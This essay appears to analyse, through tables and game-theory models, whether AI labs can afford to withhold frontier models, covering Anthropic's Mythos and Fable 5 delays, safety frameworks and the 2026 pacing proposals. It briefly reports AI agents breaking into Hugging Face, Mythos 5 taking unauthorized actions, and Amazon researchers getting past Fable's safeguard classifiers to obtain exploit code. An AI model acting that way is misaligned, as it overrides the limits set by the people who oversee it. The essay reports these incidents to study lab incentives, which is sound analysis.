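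People disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, because the official speaks for a government that is accusing these companies, and people close to the developers have reason to stress the developers' skill.

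As an invented example, suppose a lab has a model that Chinese companies would need twelve months to match without distillation, and that being ahead of them is worth $200 million a month to the lab's own products. Selling the model to developers would bring in another $300 million a month while the lead lasts.

| | Months ahead | Profit per month | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model for its own products | 12 | $200 million | $2.4 billion |
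| Sells it, and distillation saves followers one month | 11 | $500 million | $5.5 billion |
| Sells it, and distillation saves followers five months | 7 | $500 million | $3.5 billion |

Selling the model pays even if distillation cuts the lab's lead almost in half. With the lead cut that much, the lab would do better to keep the model only if sales to developers brought in less than about $143 million a month.

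The example also makes withholding look better than it is, because it assumes that nobody can distil the model through the lab's own products. Anyone with a subscription to a coding agent can collect its answers. A lab that used its model only to trade shares or search for new drugs would reveal much less. And if three labs sell models of similar quality, an imitator who can't copy one can copy another.

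Imitators can also learn from how people use a model. Abramovitch points out that Cursor can record which suggested code changes its users accept and train its own models on those choices. This helps a competitor that already has customers, whether or not it also distils the model.

The disagreement over distillation also matters for short delays. If followers mostly copy, they can't start until the model goes on sale, so a lab that waits six weeks delays them by about six weeks too, and its lead over them doesn't shrink. If they would have caught up without copying, waiting shortens the lab's lead by six weeks. Ball's warning about lost weeks therefore applies better to rivals like OpenAI and Google, which develop models independently, than to companies that depend on copying.

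### When keeping a model would pay

The next table combines these considerations for an imaginary lab, in millions of dollars a month. When the lab's machines are at full capacity, the profit from selling its best model falls by $240 million, the amount the lab could earn by using those machines for other models.

| Situation | Profit from selling | Lost in own products | Lead given away | Net gain from selling |
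|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lead, spare machines | 300 | 20 | 30 | 250 |
| Short lead, full machines | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Long lead, spare machines, no products of its own | 350 | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| Long lead, spare machines, strong products | 350 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Long lead, full machines, strong products | 110 | 150 | 100 | −140 |
| Long lead, spare machines, strong products, research at twice the speed | 350 | 150 | 400 | −200 |

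The amounts are guesses, but the pattern is probably realistic. Withholding the best model is more profitable when a lab has a long lead, strong products of its own, and either scarce computing power or large research gains. A long lead adds little to the profit from selling the best model, because the lab's second-best model is already ahead of its rivals' models. The research gains in the last row count as a cost of selling only to the extent that a sale would share them with rivals or let imitators catch up sooner.

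In late 2026 computing was scarce and the labs' own products were growing quickly, but their leads lasted only weeks. Google is best placed to use a model in its own products without selling access to it. Yet it held first place for only twelve days this fall, and in October it reported no significant speed-up of its research from AI. Anthropic reports much larger research gains and had the top-scoring model in November, but it earns most of its revenue from usage charges and would lose the most by turning developers away.

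## Models held back, and what waiting cost

Labs have sometimes kept a finished model off the market for months, and we know the dates of several cases:

| Model | In use inside the lab | General release | Wait | Cause | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | By February 2019 | November 2019 | Over 8 months | Safety | Two Brown University graduates published a copy in August |
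| Google's LaMDA | By May 2021 | March 2023, in the Bard chatbot | 22 months | Safety and reputation | OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | March 14, 2023, on request | 9 to 12 months | Safety | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | 7 months | Safety | Google announced Bard; Anthropic released Claude on the same day |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Not sold in that form | Several months or more | Commercial choice | Google matched its score and sold a related model from August 1 |
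| Mythos-class Claude | February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 | 15 weeks | Safety | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | Off sale June 12 to July 1, 2026 | 19 days | Government order | OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By October 28, 2026 | Selected users only at first | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | Not disclosed | Paused as of November 30, 2026 | Open-ended | Safety | Too early to tell |

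Google and Anthropic probably lost the most by waiting, because ChatGPT appeared while they were holding their chatbots back. Google had shown a capable chatbot in 2021 but worried about what it might say to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research. It said it began releasing Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. By then ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. Consumers have barely reacted to changes in the technical lead since, so whoever won them first had a large advantage. Still, nobody knows whether a chatbot from Anthropic, then a small company founded in 2021, would have caught on in the same way.

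OpenAI waited seven months to release GPT-4 and lost very little. During that time it launched ChatGPT on an older model, which was enough to make it the best-known AI company in the world. Microsoft also ran an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine for the last five weeks of the wait. A lab can hold back its best model without losing much if its second-best is already better than what its rivals sell.

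The olympiad model is a weaker test. In July 2025 OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and OpenAI said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. But Google reached the same score at the same competition, so OpenAI had no lead in mathematics to lose by waiting.

### Mythos and Fable 5

Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. An early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026, according to the model's system card, a safety report Anthropic published in April. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

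The partners that got access on April 7 to fix such flaws included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Anthropic (2026). Willison reported at the time that the company had set aside $100 million in usage credits for the project and did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic noted in the system card that its safety policy hadn't required it to restrict the release.

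Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so the company never sold the public the model it had in February. But it expected users to find Mythos 5 about as strong as Mythos Preview, or somewhat stronger. The 15 weeks in the table therefore measure how long Anthropic withheld that level of capability from the public.

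The safeguards changed between April and June. Anthropic built classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that divert dangerous requests to another model (Opus 4.8 at the time). In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also set the classifiers so cautiously that most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", even if that meant overly broad safeguards. The company accepted a worse product for some customers to sell it sooner, which suggests that it thought waiting more weeks would be expensive.

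Three days later Anthropic had to withdraw it. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. The order arrived on June 12 and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept selling its older ones.

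The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model point out software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. If so, the order took one lab's best model off the market for something its rivals' models could also do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

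On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

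Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". As part of it, Anthropic promised to let government testers examine models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security before releasing them broadly. That could delay later models, even if the government never issues another order.

### Other explanations for the wait

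OpenAI gave investors a different explanation for why Anthropic held Mythos back in the spring. It said Anthropic lacked the computing power to train and serve a model of that size, according to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had a reason to say this, because it was competing with Anthropic for customers and investors. But Anthropic was in fact short of computing power, and it planned to include Fable in subscriptions for only two weeks unless it had enough capacity to continue.

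A shortage of computers doesn't explain whom Anthropic chose to serve, though. A lab with too few computers and a uniquely strong model would normally sell to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead offered free usage to companies and open-source groups that could fix security holes. The shortage may have made this choice cheaper, because computers not running Mythos could serve customers who paid for older models.

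Stratechery sympathizes with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing, and notes that Anthropic released a version of the supposedly too dangerous model two months later. The warnings surely brought Anthropic publicity, and the company could have welcomed it while also being sincere about the danger. Publicity alone wouldn't have required Anthropic to divert staff to safeguards, or to refuse biologists the full model after they had paid for it.

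Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI did not know what effect cheap machine-written text would have, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had a list of working attacks on real software, so its case for waiting depended much less on guesswork.

### What the wait cost Anthropic

On October 21 Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. One was holding back the Mythos-class models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

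The dates of rival releases support this. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first rival model to come within a point of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, and it went on sale around July 9. Anthropic therefore had Mythos-level capability for about 135 days before a customer could buy anything similar elsewhere:

| Period (2026) | Days | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld by Anthropic, February 24 to June 9 | 105 | 78% |
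| On sale, June 9 to 12 | 3 | 2% |
| Off sale by government order, June 12 to July 1 | 19 | 14% |
| On sale again, July 1 to about July 9 | 8 | 6% |

The public could buy Fable for only eleven of those 135 days. That comparison overstates how much of its lead Anthropic gave up, since no lab sells a model on the day its staff first use it. Counting from April 7, when Anthropic gave outside companies access to the model, its own decision to wait accounts for 63 of 93 days. OpenAI may also have been running GPT-5.6 Sol internally for weeks before July, in which case Anthropic's real lead was shorter than 135 days.

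Anthropic still led when it released the model. Fable 5 went straight to the top of the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the launch. But by waiting, Anthropic had given up much of the time in which it could sell its lead. In October, eight months after its staff had started using Mythos, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

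Anthropic's revenue shows little sign of a loss from withholding Mythos, its best model. Run-rate revenue rose by more than half between April and late May, while the model was held back. It might have risen faster with Mythos on sale, but if Anthropic's computers were already at capacity, Mythos would mostly have taken computing away from other paying customers. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Fable was available and GPT-5.6 Sol had matched it. An April release might have won customers who stayed through the summer, but too much else changed in those months to confirm that from the revenue figures.

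Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If having Fable on sale would have raised that by 10 percent, the nine weeks from April 7 to June 9 cost the company roughly $800 million, and the 19 days of the government order cost about $240 million. Together, these losses come to less than a tenth of one quarter's revenue. The 10 percent is a guess, and a much higher figure is possible because some customers would pay twice as much to use the model.

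The June order comes closest to a clean experiment, because the government chose the timing for reasons unrelated to demand or to rivals' releases. Anthropic could compare customers who started using Fable in its first three days with similar customers who did not, and see which group spent more on other labs' models in July. Ramp and OpenRouter could try a similar comparison with their own records.

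### Gemini 4 Carbon and the mathematics models

Only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon when it began its twelve days in first place, so Google could make very little money from the lead. Google also lost very little by limiting access, because Carbon was only one point ahead, and on November 18 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which was cheaper and slightly stronger.

Google may have been testing Carbon's safety, or may have lacked the machines to serve it widely. It may also have seen little point in a full launch when a cheaper replacement was three weeks away. A restricted release still let Google claim the top score, which could help it with investors and recruits even if few customers could use the model.

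Anthropic's unreleased models have also become known through the problems they solve. An internal model produced the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how much computing certain basic problems require. Later that month, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had worked out in under half an hour where the unexplained numbers in a widely used encryption standard came from. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

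These results show that the lab had something stronger than the public could buy, but not how long the lab had held it back. The proof by Alman and Vassilevska Williams appeared on October 5, and Fable 5.2 went on sale five weeks later. If the model used for the proof was Fable 5.2, the wait may have been no more than ordinary testing. If Anthropic had a much stronger model in October and still hasn't sold it, the wait has already lasted two months.

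A lab loses few sales by withholding a model for this kind of work, since few customers pay for proofs of famous theorems. The results also advertise the lab's next product. But the same model might be worth far more in software engineering, and those are the customers who would switch to a rival while they waited.

### The measures of November 30

Amodei's essay of November 30 announced three measures, which limit different activities:

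| Measure | What it stops | How long | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve | Sales of current models |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable | The first 14 days after training | Other uses of the model |

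The press sometimes confused the pretraining pause with the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was delaying a release by six weeks, but that figure applies only to pretraining. The release pause has no end date. Amodei wrote that it had pushed back some launches, so Anthropic probably has at least one finished or nearly finished model. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

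The training delay could run past January if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

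A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the training delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfer is better evidence of a sacrifice than the delay, because a company doesn't normally move 100 scarce specialists off its main product between training runs.

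Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, doubt that the six-week training delay will slow AI much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

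Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American labs are. Both views could be right. If the next model takes as long to build as planned, it could reach customers up to six weeks late, which is a long time when the lead changes every few weeks. But researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and apply them once training starts, so the lab may lose little progress. If so, the delay is a poor test of whether a lab could survive a real stop.

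The 14-day waiting period could matter more if Anthropic kept it up, because each wait slows the use of one model to build the next and the delays can accumulate. The group estimates that applying it to each new model throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks development should stop altogether.

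The release pause is the measure most likely to make Anthropic lose customers, though the company is in a good position to bear that for now. Fable 5.2 was still in first place in mid-November, but if its lead lasts only as long as Opus 5.5's did, the lead will end around December 15. Anthropic would then be selling the second-best model while possibly holding back a better one.

Investors reacted calmly, but the news came too late to lower the price at which Anthropic had sold its shares. The stock offering raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the measures eleven days after the shares began trading, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

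An earlier pause may be a better guide. In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents, one involving unauthorized actions by Mythos 5, and stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause. Anthropic was back in first place by September 1 with Fable 5.1. It evidently could lose several weeks of training and still lead, although that is less impressive if its main rival had also paused.

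Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances leave it no choice.

### Models that nobody announced

Labs cited safety as a reason in six of the nine cases in the first table, and a shortage of computing power in none. This probably reflects what labs announce more than why they wait. A company gains much more respect by saying it held a model back to protect the public than by saying it had too few machines or wanted to sell its old model for another month. Altman's remark in August 2025 about lacking the capacity to offer better models is an exception, but it was too vague to include in the table.

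Labs are also late to disclose that they held a model back, or disclose it only when something else brings it to light. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview because it needed partners to use it, and OpenAI revealed its olympiad model because it wanted credit for the score. Outsiders didn't learn that the first Claude had existed since spring 2022 until Anthropic was ready to sell it. Labs may turn out to have held back other models from 2026 for just as long.

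Counting the missing cases wouldn't necessarily suggest that labs are freer to wait. Some unreleased models were surely disappointing, and a lab gives up nothing by dropping a model nobody would buy. Others were early versions that the lab improved for a few weeks and then sold under another name. The cases that matter most for premise 4 are those where a lab had a clearly better model, could have served it at a profit, and still held it back. Mythos may be the only such case in the table, and even then the lab was short of machines.

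A lab could settle much of this by publishing the date its staff first used each model widely and the date customers could first buy it. Anthropic has already published the first of these dates for Mythos Preview.

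## Whether a lab can wait alone

Anthropic held Mythos back for months and was still in front when it released that level of capability to the public. This is awkward for premise 4, which holds that a lab that waits alone loses because its rivals don't wait. But people who say that competition "forces" labs to release can mean three different things:

- Waiting would ruin the lab, because it would fall too far behind to recover.
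- Waiting would cost the lab customers or money that it could bear to lose.
- The lab's leaders want to release the model anyway, and competition is the reason they give.

Showing that waiting is ruinous would take an example of a lab that waited and then couldn't pay for its next model. Google held back LaMDA for 22 months and missed the start of the chatbot market, but it had income from its search business, and it topped the Artificial Analysis index this October. Anthropic has no such business, but according to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion in cash. A pause that cost a tenth of one quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion, would use up 1.3 percent of that cash. Several years of waiting would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has promised to spend almost seven times its cash, mostly on computing.

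If a lab can bear the loss from waiting, we would expect it to lose sales or part of its lead during the delay and then carry on. The Mythos delay seems to fit this pattern.

The best evidence that leaders simply prefer to release would be a lab that kept releasing after its rivals had agreed to wait. Statements by lab employees are weaker evidence. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) mentions a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They probably meant it, but people can feel intense pressure to avoid a loss that would do their company little harm.

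Labs also have some control over how much pressure they face. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Sam Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI this year, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

### The release decision as a game

Suppose two labs, A and B, each have a finished model and can release it now or spend six more weeks on safety. If both wait, both avoid paying extra for computing at short notice, and neither loses customers to the other. The next table gives A's profit in millions of dollars, and B's is the same with the roles reversed. In the last column, any lab that releases early also has $25 million in expected costs from accidents and lawsuits.

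| A | B | A's profit, no accident costs | A's profit, $25 million accident costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 60 | 60 |
| Releases | Waits | 80 | 55 |
| Waits | Releases | 20 | 20 |
| Releases | Releases | 50 | 25 |

Without accident costs, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A earns more by releasing, whether B waits ($80 million instead of $60 million) or releases ($50 million instead of $20 million), and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and earn $50 million each, although each would have earned $60 million if both had waited. A promise to wait doesn't help, because each lab gains by breaking it. But a lab that waits alone still makes $20 million, so a lab can be "forced" to release in this sense even if waiting wouldn't ruin it.

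With accident costs of $25 million, each lab would wait if it were sure the other would, because 60 is more than 55. Economists call this an assurance game. If B releases, A still does slightly better by releasing too. Let p be the chance that B waits. A should wait if

60p + 20(1 − p) > 55p + 25(1 − p), which gives p > 1/2

A promise is useful here, because a lab that believes it has no reason to break its own.

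In this example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if accident costs are below $20 million and an assurance game if they are between $20 million and $30 million. Above $30 million, a lab should wait whatever its rival does. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to think labs are in that last position. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes him as saying that AI companies face "significant liability" and that every lab has the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also thinks each company can pace itself. They may be right about ordinary accidents, but liability is weaker at deterring a catastrophe because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

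Labs also play this game every few weeks, which makes waiting easier to sustain. Suppose both labs in the prisoner's dilemma wait each time, but if either breaks the pattern, both release early from then on. Let δ be how much a lab values its profit from the next round compared with this one. Waiting pays if

60/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 50δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 2/3

When the next release is only weeks away, most companies would value it at far more than two thirds of the current one. A lab that expected one of the next few models to decide the whole race would value the next release less. Labs can also punish a rival only for what they can see, which includes the day it releases a model but not how much it already uses that model in its own research.

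### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analyzed a race in which the first AI finished determines the outcome for every team. Each of n teams has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

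Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it loses the safety it cut. The gain and the loss balance when

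es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. More teams, more enmity between them and a lower μ all make the race more dangerous. A low μ means that skill matters little compared with taking risks.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and e is 1, so that a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The second-best team drops safety altogether because it has nothing to lose. The best team can then afford only as much safety as its lead in capability, which averages μ/(n + 1). With μ also equal to 1, the chances of disaster are:

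| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when AI labs know more about each other. They know a good deal, since independent testers score every new model within days.

However, the model fits commercial releases badly. It assumes a single race, whereas a lab that falls to second place in October can be first again in November. A bad commercial release also hurts the lab that made it more than it hurts rivals, and customers may avoid an unsafe product, so cutting safety doesn't always help a lab win. The model fits much better with a race to build AI that designs its own successors, if the first lab to get there would keep its lead.

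### How labs write rivals into their rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI announced the current version in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One problem is that OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions. The clause covers safeguards rather than release dates, but a lab allowed to relax its safeguards may also release sooner, because safeguards take time to build.

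OpenAI has also accepted burdens that no rival had to match. This summer, some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead, which is a lot when computing is scarce. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, describes such safeguards as guiding the pace of the company's own development.

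On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI began selling the model two days later.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given rivals a larger role over time:

| Version | What it says about rivals |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
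| 2.0, October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It drops the implied promise to pause, and will adopt some stronger safeguards only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It revises the threshold for AI-driven research, which triggers its promises to delay |

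Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February version changed Anthropic's starting point from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless, to weaker ones, which it strengthens if rivals are careful.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as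 good.

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is the right strategy in an assurance game, and its promise to delay while far ahead resembles the behavior of the leader in the race model, who can be as careful as its lead allows. Neither promise covers a rival who is both close and careless, as premise 4 describes. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The leading lab has recently changed every few weeks, so Anthropic could hardly claim that no competitor was near. The clauses about rivals therefore probably didn't require the release pause of November 30.

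Williams and Freund defend the February change, with reservations. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They would rather have a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. Their reservations are that a pause would have been a credible warning that could push governments to act, and that the eleven other companies with similar frameworks might now weaken theirs. They were less worried than some other critics because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, though it did so nine months after dropping the promise.

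### The race to the top

Dario Amodei argues that competition can improve safety as well as reduce it, an effect he calls the "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one gives his account some support, although companies can copy a weakened framework just as easily.

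If Anthropic had to lead in order to influence anyone, the strategy could itself become a reason to release models. In October, according to Constantin, Amodei said the strategy only works for a company at the frontier. In November he added that it also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. A company in second place can still be at the frontier, so the strategy may give Anthropic a reason not to fall a year behind, but it hardly requires Anthropic to release each model before OpenAI does.

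### The proposal to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that labs slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone.
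2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Labs in an assurance game have no way to check that the others are really waiting, and the evaluators would give them one. Evaluators could report on safety and keep capabilities confidential, which matters because the race model becomes more dangerous when teams learn about each other's capabilities. Elon Musk suggested this summer that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, but that would reveal capabilities as well as safety.

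Amodei doesn't think democracies can slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This is premise 4 applied to countries instead of companies, and it gives the labs much more time to wait than the few weeks that usually separate them.

The heads of the other top labs answered the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Early that afternoon, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman later explained that progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be. OpenAI also committed to letting evaluators in.

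Ten days after this, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on the same day. The endorsements may still have been sincere, since Amodei had said that pacing wouldn't halt progress, and the companies must have nearly finished those models by September 12. But a lab gives up almost nothing by agreeing in public, and a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also agree, hoping that its rivals would slow down.

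Zuckerberg kept Meta out of the talks and said each company should make its own technology safe. Meta was also still catching up, and a lab that is behind has more to lose from a shared speed limit than the leader does.

### Why an agreement is legally difficult

American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own but restricts agreements between competitors. On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, claiming that the public exchange six days earlier was part of an illegal agreement. They argue that subscribers get less for their money when progress slows. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

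Courts might be suspicious of an agreement to wait. In the game, each lab earns $60 million if both wait and $50 million if both release, so two labs that cared nothing about safety would still want to agree to wait, and their customers would get the better model six weeks later. But proving that labs made an illegal agreement is harder than showing that it would be profitable, and three executives publicly praising a competitor's essay may not amount to an illegal agreement.

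Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. A lab can invite evaluators in without permission, so antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to the limits on speed, the part of the plan that would slow labs the most.

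### What the critics say

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls an agreement on speed limits a cartel. He argues that auditors and reporting rules cost a large lab little but could put a startup out of business, so the leading labs would be protecting themselves in the name of safety. He also quotes David Sacks, a former Trump official, who accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that favor it.

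This is a fair objection to a joint slowdown, which could raise the labs' profits whether or not it made anyone safer. It doesn't explain why a lab would slow down alone, since that lab would lose customers to its rivals. Trent accepts inviting evaluators into one's own company. On the night of the essay, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know it was a bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic partly accepted the challenge eleven weeks later.

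Other critics think the labs' own steps are far too small. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of the "top" in its "race to the top" woefully inadequate. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which draws other labs into both races, although Amodei admits that a company can influence others without being first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the company looks great to people who think careful engineering can solve AI safety problems. If the problems go well beyond that, as he fears, waiting six weeks might not make a lab's model safe, even if the lab lost nothing by waiting.

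### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 26 that the company would admit evaluators by itself but would take other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed training and paused releases without any agreement from its rivals.

Filings tend to be cautious, and Anthropic may have wanted to avoid promising investors a sacrifice it hadn't yet decided to make. A week before the filing, the company had said it would publish a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

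Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the filing's section on risks ran to about 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. But Mowshowitz thought the filing played down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. That would be understandable in a document meant to sell shares, and it is a reason not to take the filing's account of competition too literally.

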